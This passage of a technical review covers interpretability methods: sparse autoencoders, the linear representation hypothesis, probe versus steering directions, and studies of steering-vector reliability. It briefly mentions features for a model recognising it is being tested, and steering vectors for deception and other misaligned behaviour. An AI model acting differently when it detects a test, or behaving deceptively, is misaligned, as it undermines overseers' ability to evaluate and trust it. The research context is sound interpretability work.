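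Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start, fitted a dictionary to it, and found another Arabic feature, whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic feature. Such agreement is encouraging, but two dictionaries can also agree because both reflect the same text. Researchers need other tests to find out whether a feature is related to what the model learned in training.

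Heap and colleagues (2026), whose work Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, found that in several settings autoencoders for models with random weights had average interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a model learned a feature in training. As with the saliency maps that changed little after randomisation, a result that looks meaningful may come from the input, because text has structure of its own and a random network can preserve some of it.

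Interventions provide better evidence. An autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output, so a feature's effect on that output is an independent check. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script. That wouldn't happen if the feature only described the text and had no role in the model's predictions.

Even when an autoencoder's features are real, simpler methods may work as well for a known concept. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using autoencoder features outperformed those using the last token's activation. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary probes a better way to combine information from all the tokens, and much of the autoencoders' apparent advantage may come from comparing them with weak probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two studies also differ in other ways. Either way,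 autoencoders should not be expected to help most with classifying concepts that someone has already labelled.

### Searching a conversation for unexpected features

By 2026, Anthropic was using sparse autoencoders mainly for that kind of open-ended search. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaves in a worrying way and look for important features active in that transcript, such as features for distress or recognising a test. They can then use these features as probes on other transcripts or include them in attribution graphs.

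There are often too many feature activations to read. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply gives 50,000 activations, many of which concern punctuation, grammar or the choice of a particular word. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore tried averaging the residual stream over each conversation turn before training the autoencoder. In this example, that would leave 100 activations.

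They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of the correct answer, 88. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the averaged one was about incorrect answers to number puzzles.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged both kinds of feature on a larger set of turns. It preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, which often contain specific words from the text. These results, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, suggest that averaging helps show what a conversation is about but loses the detail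 needed to locate a feature at a particular word.

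## 2023–2026: does the direction that reads a concept also change it?

Probes, differences of means and sparse autoencoders all produce directions, and researchers often use one direction both to detect a concept and to steer a model towards it. That makes sense if each concept has a single direction that serves both purposes. Papers often justify such methods by citing the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues found five papers on Google Scholar that used the phrase up to 2022, and 612 by December 2025. Many of these assumed the hypothesis without testing it.

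The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the weak form is that some are. Neither form includes the claim that the same direction both measures a concept and changes it.

### How measuring relates to intervening

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) examine how the direction that reads a concept relates to the one that changes it. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". As Lee and colleagues explain, Park and colleagues distinguish three claims about a concept: the differences between the paired words share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

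A toy vocabulary shows how the second and third claims can involve different vectors. Suppose that a model knows four words, with these unembedding columns:

- king = (0, 0)
- queen = (1, 0)
- roi = (1, 1)
- reine = (2, 1)

The step from male to female is g = (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is t = (1, 1) for both genders. For an activation h, the dot product g · h is the score of "queen" minus the score of "king", so g measures which gender the next word is likely to have. But adding g to h also raises the score of "roi" by 1 relative to "king", which pushes the model towards French.

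To change only the gender, we need a step perpendicular to t, such as v = (1, -1). Adding v raises "queen" over "king" and "reine" over "roi" by 1, without raising either language over the other. The direction that measures gender, g, is 45 degrees from v, the direction that changes it.

Park and colleagues connect the two by replacing the ordinary dot product of two vectors x and y with

xᵀC⁻¹y

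where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. They call this the causal inner product. It is meant to make concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular to each other. Multiplying a measuring direction by C⁻¹ then gives the intervening direction. In the toy vocabulary, C⁻¹g is (4, -4), which points along v.

So even in the theory that unites the two roles, a researcher who works with ordinary coordinates needs two different vectors. The theory also covers only the last layer, where the unembedding is applied directly to the activation. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in middle layers, and nobody has explained why. They add that perpendicular concept vectors are weak evidence for the theory, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

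### Days on a circle

The best-known counterexample to the strong form comes from Engels and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the days are evenly spaced, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (-0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (-0.90, -0.43). The offset from Monday to Tuesday is (-0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (-1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and at an angle back toward Wednesday instead of forward toward Friday. Moving every day forward by one requires rotating the activation by 51 degrees, which no single steering vector can do.

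Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Some language models represent the numbers in two-digit additions as a spiral, and a recurrent network represented the positions of tokens in concentric layers.

A linear probe could still read the day from the circle. The projection onto Thursday's direction is 1 for Thursday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Thursday, and the same works for the other six days. Lee and colleagues' definition requires only that a linear map predict the feature accurately enough, so the days of the week would count as linearly represented. Yet they also list the circle as a counterexample. The circle does contradict the idea that "one day later" is a direction, which is the idea that matters for steering.

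The circle refutes only the strong form, and Lee and colleagues question whether the weak form is a scientific hypothesis at all. They note that its defenders can easily exclude a failed case, and that models keep changing, so evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. Statistical tests don't solve the problem. For example, rejecting the idea that activations and attributes are paired at random doesn't establish that the representation is linear. Lee and colleagues recommend naming the model, layer, feature and dataset, which solves the problem because a claim that specific can be proved wrong.

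They add that if such a claim fails, existing experiments with probes or steering vectors would remain valid as observations, but researchers could no longer cite the hypothesis as a reason to prefer linear methods to non-linear ones in that setting.

### Filters and patterns

In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues explained why reading a signal and describing it require different vectors. They distinguish between a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal from many measurements, and a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in those measurements. A good filter must also cancel noise, so it may put weight on a measurement that contains none of the signal but helps predict the noise.

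Suppose activations have two coordinates. True statements average 1 higher than false ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Within each group, each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with the length of the statement. If the values are normally distributed, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one on the first coordinate alone 76% of the time.

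The second coordinate says nothing about truth, but it reveals much of the noise in the first. The best linear classifier uses it:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ - μ₀), which points along (1, -0.8)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the two groups, and Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. This filter ranks 88% of the pairs correctly, but it points about 39 degrees away from the difference of means. Adding (1, -0.8) to the activation of a false statement raises the first coordinate by 1, as intended. It also lowers the second coordinate, which truth does not affect, by 0.8.

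Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. Here Σ(1, -0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along (1, 0). The earlier toy example with nouns had the same problem, although it had no noise and the probe was always right.

The argument shows that the two directions can differ, but it doesn't show that the pattern is better for steering, because that depends on how later layers read the activation. If they used the filter, a step of length one along it would raise their reading by 1.28, while an equal step along the difference of means would raise it by only 1. The case for the difference of means is that it moves activations the way real changes in the concept do, so it should be less likely to produce combinations that the model never encounters.

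### Truth directions

Early experiments favoured steering with the difference of means. Inference-time intervention made LLaMA more truthful when it used the difference of means than when it used probe weights. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction using sets of true and false statements. Sadeghi and Becker cite both studies in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) as evidence that the difference of means can steer better than a trained probe. They add that Marks and Tegmark also probed with a covariance-adjusted version, which corresponds to the filter in the toy example.

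These comparisons cover only one concept, truth, and they test two fixed directions at strengths the researchers chose, rather than at strengths that produce equal side effects.

### AxBench: 500 concepts per test

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of concepts in *AXBENCH*. They took the concepts from feature descriptions in a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, sampling 500 for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model. For each concept, they built a training set of 144 examples, half of which contained the concept.

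They tested detection on new examples, including difficult ones in which a related word had a different meaning. Each method scored every token, and a text's score was the highest of its token scores.

To test steering, the researchers had the models follow ordinary instructions while each method pushed them towards a concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. A vector that fills every answer with the Golden Gate Bridge gets no credit if the answers ignore the question. The researchers used five instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and tested it on five others.

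Methods based on activations did best at detection, with the difference of means among the leaders. Writing the concept into the prompt was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task, and the difference of means beat them at both. Wu and colleagues also tested the autoencoders using labelled examples to choose a feature, since the other methods had access to those examples.

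The training data may have favoured the methods that learn from labels. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote most of those without it. A difference of means can pick up the difference between the two models' writing as well as the concept, which would help it in the detection test, where the texts came from the same two models. A feature from a sparse autoencoder didn't have this advantage. The difficult examples reduce the advantage if GPT-4o mini wrote those too, as the description of the procedure suggests, but it remains for the other examples.

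The prompting result is less open to this objection because the steering test evaluated the answers themselves. But it doesn't show that the directions were wrong. An instruction can affect every layer and adapt to each question, while a steering vector makes the same change whatever the user asks.

One of the methods, ReFT-r1, was new and learns a single vector w for each concept, which it uses for both detection and steering. It detects the concept from the positive part of h · w, and steers by adding w, scaled by the average of the strongest detections in the text. Training adjusts w to make the model more likely to write the example texts, and penalises weak detections elsewhere. ReFT-r1 was competitive at both tasks, and was the only activation-based method that came near fine-tuning and prompting at steering. A single direction can therefore be good at both reading and steering if researchers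 train it for both, even if a different direction would be best for each.

### Between the filter and the pattern

Sadeghi and Becker tested where between the filter and the pattern each task works best. They computed a series of directions

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ - μ₀), scaled to length one

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction takes full account of the covariance, like the filter. As λ grows, it approaches the difference of means. In the toy example, λ = 1 gives a direction 22 degrees from the difference of means, and λ = 10 gives one that is 4 degrees away. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate within the groups, because the scale of activations differs enormously between models.

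They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer just before the middle. They used TruthfulQA answers for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They measured reading by how often a direction ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it. They measured steering by how much the gap changed between the true answer and the best false one, or between positive and negative words.

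They compared the directions' effects at strengths where each one changed the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same small amount, so that no direction could look better just because it was applied more strongly.

| Concept | Model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ | The same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
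| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The last two columns give each effect as a multiple of the difference of means' effect. In every row, the best direction for steering is closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading is. The best reading directions ranked 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. The order held in 59 of 60 combinations when the researchers tried ten layers.

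For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, the direction that read the concept best steered poorly, with about a quarter of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it seemed to steer nearly as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered better than either, beating the difference of means by 27% to 56% on new reviews. But the probe had used whole reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the start of a closing sentence. When both used the same texts, the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

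Gemma's ratio of 1.30 for truthfulness is an exception to the general pattern, because the direction at λ = τ steered better than the difference of means. For the matched texts, the researchers had removed an instruction from the prompt, which cut the effect of the difference of means by two-thirds. The ratio is therefore high more because the difference of means steered weakly than because the reading direction steered strongly. Still, the result shows that changing the prompt can decide which direction looks better.

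Sadeghi and Becker also tested the explanation based on patterns. If the output responds only to the part of a step that lies along the difference of means, the effect of any direction should depend on its angle to that difference and on how large a step the limit on side effects allows. The predicted curves closely matched the shape of the measured ones, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. At λ = 10τ, the predicted and measured values for truthfulness in Llama were both 0.74. In Gemma the predictions were consistently too low, apparently because its difference of means includes a large component that has little to do with the concept.

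The third concept was "unknown", meaning that a model has no correct answer to a question. The researchers labelled 4,000 factual questions by whether any of six answers from the model was right. They then steered along the difference of means, at a strength that caused the same small side effect. Among inconsistent wrong answers, steering turned an additional 44% into "I don't know" in Llama, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma. Among wrong answers that the model repeated at least four times in five, the figures were 5%, 4% and 2%. A random direction changed 7%, 9% and 1% of the inconsistent answers, so random disturbance alone does not explain the effect.

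For this concept, the best reading direction steered less well in Llama, at 32%, but about equally well in Qwen and Gemma, so the split between reading and steering is not universal. Most examples labelled "unknown" were questions the models already declined to answer, so the direction may represent a tendency to decline more than an awareness of not knowing.

Reading and steering directions also transfer differently between models. If a matrix M converts model A's activations into model B's, then M also converts A's steering vectors, because a steering vector is a change in the activation. A probe w scores activations, so using A's probe on B requires a second matrix, N, that converts B's activations into A's. For an activation h from B, the score is w · (Nh), which equals (Nᵀw) · h, so the probe for B is Nᵀw.

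Across 12 combinations of concept and model pair, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance. The transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 combinations. But the two percentages measure different things, and only three combinations met the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for a clear result.

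Their ranking of reading directions seems to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that the difference of means was among the best detectors. One likely reason is that the studies tested different concepts. Texts about a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge differ a great deal from other texts, so their average activations may be far apart compared with the noise. True and false answers to the same question are otherwise very similar, so cancelling the noise helps a classifier more. Wu and colleagues also had only 144 examples per concept, too few to estimate the covariance of thousands of coordinates well.

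### Inputs that move the wrong way

The difference of means may be the better steering direction, but steering with it can still fail. Tan and colleagues (2024) reported that some behaviours resisted steering at every layer and strength, that the effect varied a great deal between inputs for the same behaviour, and that on some inputs steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Part of the effect on individual inputs came from biases unrelated to the behaviour.

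*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis by Joschka Braun, examines activations to explain why steering vectors can be unreliable. Braun applied contrastive activation addition at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat for 36 behaviours. He computed each vector from 250 pairs of answers, then tested on 500 new questions whether it raised the score of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to the other answer.

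On average, the vector raised the relative score, but it lowered the score for about a third of the inputs. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the average gain was 2.1 to 3.2 points, depending on how the researcher built the vector. A gain of that size multiplies the odds of the intended answer by 8 to 23. For the six hardest, steering lowered the score for about half of the inputs, and some vectors lowered it on average.

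Two properties of the training activations were related to success. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the difference within each pair and the final vector. When agreement is low, the differences largely cancel out when averaged. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the easiest behaviours and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

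The other property is how well the vector separates the two groups of answers. The thesis measures it with

d' = distance between the group averages along the vector / typical spread within a group

In the toy example of truth, d' is 1 along the difference of means. Behaviours with a higher d' were easier to steer, and steering shifted them in the wrong direction on fewer inputs.

Trained classifiers separated the two groups of answers even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a concept can be readable when a vector can't change it, because the classifiers were scored on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, and with that many dimensions a classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random.

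The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well, but one of its experiments complicates this. Braun also built vectors from six other kinds of prompt, some of which included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. When the prompts used only instructions, the activation differences pointed in much more similar directions, so for most behaviours ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the same vector as the full set. These vectors still steered no better on average.

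Higher agreement therefore doesn't by itself make a vector more effective. An instruction that appears in every pair adds the same difference to all of them, even if it is unrelated to the model's choice of answer. Agreement is useful for comparing behaviours when the prompts have the same form, but it would be a poor guide for choosing prompts.

The seven kinds of prompt also produced very different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. But a behaviour that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with the others. This suggests that much of the difficulty of steering comes from the behaviour or the questions that test it, and that better examples alone would not remove that difficulty.

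### Does separation predict success?

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and got a different answer. The behaviours included double spacing, talking like a pirate, neuroticism, deception and imitating Marie Curie. Bas and Novak built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the resulting text showed the trait. These ratings had almost no correlation (-0.045) with the separation between the positive and negative examples.

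The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the thesis. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as the difference between activations and in another as the difference in how strongly the example texts expressed the trait. If they meant the activations, their measure leaves out the spread within each group. Doubling both the distance between the group averages and the spread would double such a measure but leave d' unchanged. If they meant the texts, the result is not evidence about the geometry of activations.

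The two studies also measured different outcomes. The thesis measured a choice between two given answers at a moderate strength, while Bas and Novak scored open-ended text at strengths from 1 to 20. They found that the trait became more visible up to a moderate strength, then faded as the text became incoherent. An average over such runs depends partly on how soon the text becomes incoherent. Their result is a reason not to choose vectors by their length or by how extreme the examples are, but it is not good evidence against d'.

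Bas and Novak propose that the kind of behaviour matters most. They compared steering a model towards each behaviour to prompting the same model to adopt it.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of people, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that a vector can amplify a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is reasonable and would explain why a vector that makes a model more anxious is easier to find than one that makes it write like Marie Curie. But the evidence is mixed even within the paper. In the experiment on strength, pirates and similar types reached the highest scores, and personality traits peaked lower. The researchers also added all the vectors at a single layer, so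 the ones for public figures might work better at another.

The table also makes steering look better than it is, because it scores only the trait. Across all behaviours, steered answers scored 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 80 and about 88. AxBench's scoring penalises answers that ignore the question, so the apparent tie on personality traits might well disappear under it.

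### Directions that the output can read

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looks at the layers after the edit instead of the examples used to build the vector. Billa applies the logit lens to a layer, which requires no training, and measures how often the correct next token ranks first. A layer where this happens for 68% of the prompts scores 0.68.

Billa reasons that because a model's final step is roughly linear, passing a steering vector d through the unembedding as if it were an activation shows which tokens it would promote. The vector should steer well if it promotes the target token rather than unrelated ones. A high logit lens score means that the model already represents the answers in a form that the unembedding can decode, so the difference between two answers' representations should point towards the right tokens.

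The first test, on five mixed sets of prompts about arithmetic, geography and similar subjects, showed no significant relation between a concept's score and how well it steered. Billa suspected that differences between the sets, such as the number of possible answers, were masking a relation, and so built 25 sets with two answers each and prompts of the same form. In each of five models, the highest score at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest gain in the target token's probability across 24 of these sets.

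Those correlations are partly due to concepts with a score of zero, for which steering almost never works. Many such concepts can produce a high correlation even if the score doesn't help anyone choose between the others. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models, but only about 0.5 in the other two.

Steering also had little effect for some concepts. A concept about odd and even numbers scored 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003. The vector didn't promote the word "odd", which ranked 13,440th in the list of tokens. A concept about gender scored 0.50, but steering added only 0.012. That vector did promote "she", but the model already gave the word a probability of about 0.4.

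An ordinary linear probe was right more than 93% of the time at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, including the first, but steering at early layers had no effect, so probe accuracy was no help in choosing a layer to steer. For four of the five original sets, the layer with the highest logit-lens score was the best layer for steering or practically as good. For the fifth, geography, the highest-scoring layer was three layers too late, and steering there had almost no effect.

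Billa describes concepts as non-linearly encoded at layers where the logit lens cannot read them. The probe result is evidence against this, since a linear classifier could read at least the distinction it was trained on. It is more accurate to say that the information is linearly encoded, but in directions that the logit lens does not yet map to the right words. The tuned lens, which corrects for this, read the concepts several layers earlier, but it was a worse guide to where to steer and identified the best layer only for geography.

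Billa's vectors worked best near the end of the network, between layers 22 and 24 of Gemma's 26. Adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but adding one at layer 13 did nothing. In Llama 2, by contrast, Panickssery and colleagues had found that vectors for traits such as sycophancy worked best a little before the middle of the network.

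The difference between the tasks could explain this conflict. Billa's tests count steering as successful if it makes one token more likely. A vector added near the end of the network can do this almost directly, as in the toy model with the words "good" and "bad". Sycophancy isn't tied to a single token, so the vector must be added early enough for later layers to turn a change of attitude into a choice of words. Billa's refusal example fits this explanation, because steering at the middle layer worked, and Billa attributes the result to how well the direction separates the two groups rather than to the logit lens.

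The distinction between filter and pattern explains why probe weights differ from the difference of means at one layer, and Sadeghi and Becker's predictions support that explanation. But it can't explain why Braun's and Billa's vectors failed for some behaviours and layers, because both used differences of means throughout. Those failures must occur either because the examples have no direction in common or because the later layers do not respond to the one they share. Neither study measured the other's predictor, so we can't tell from their results which cause is more common.
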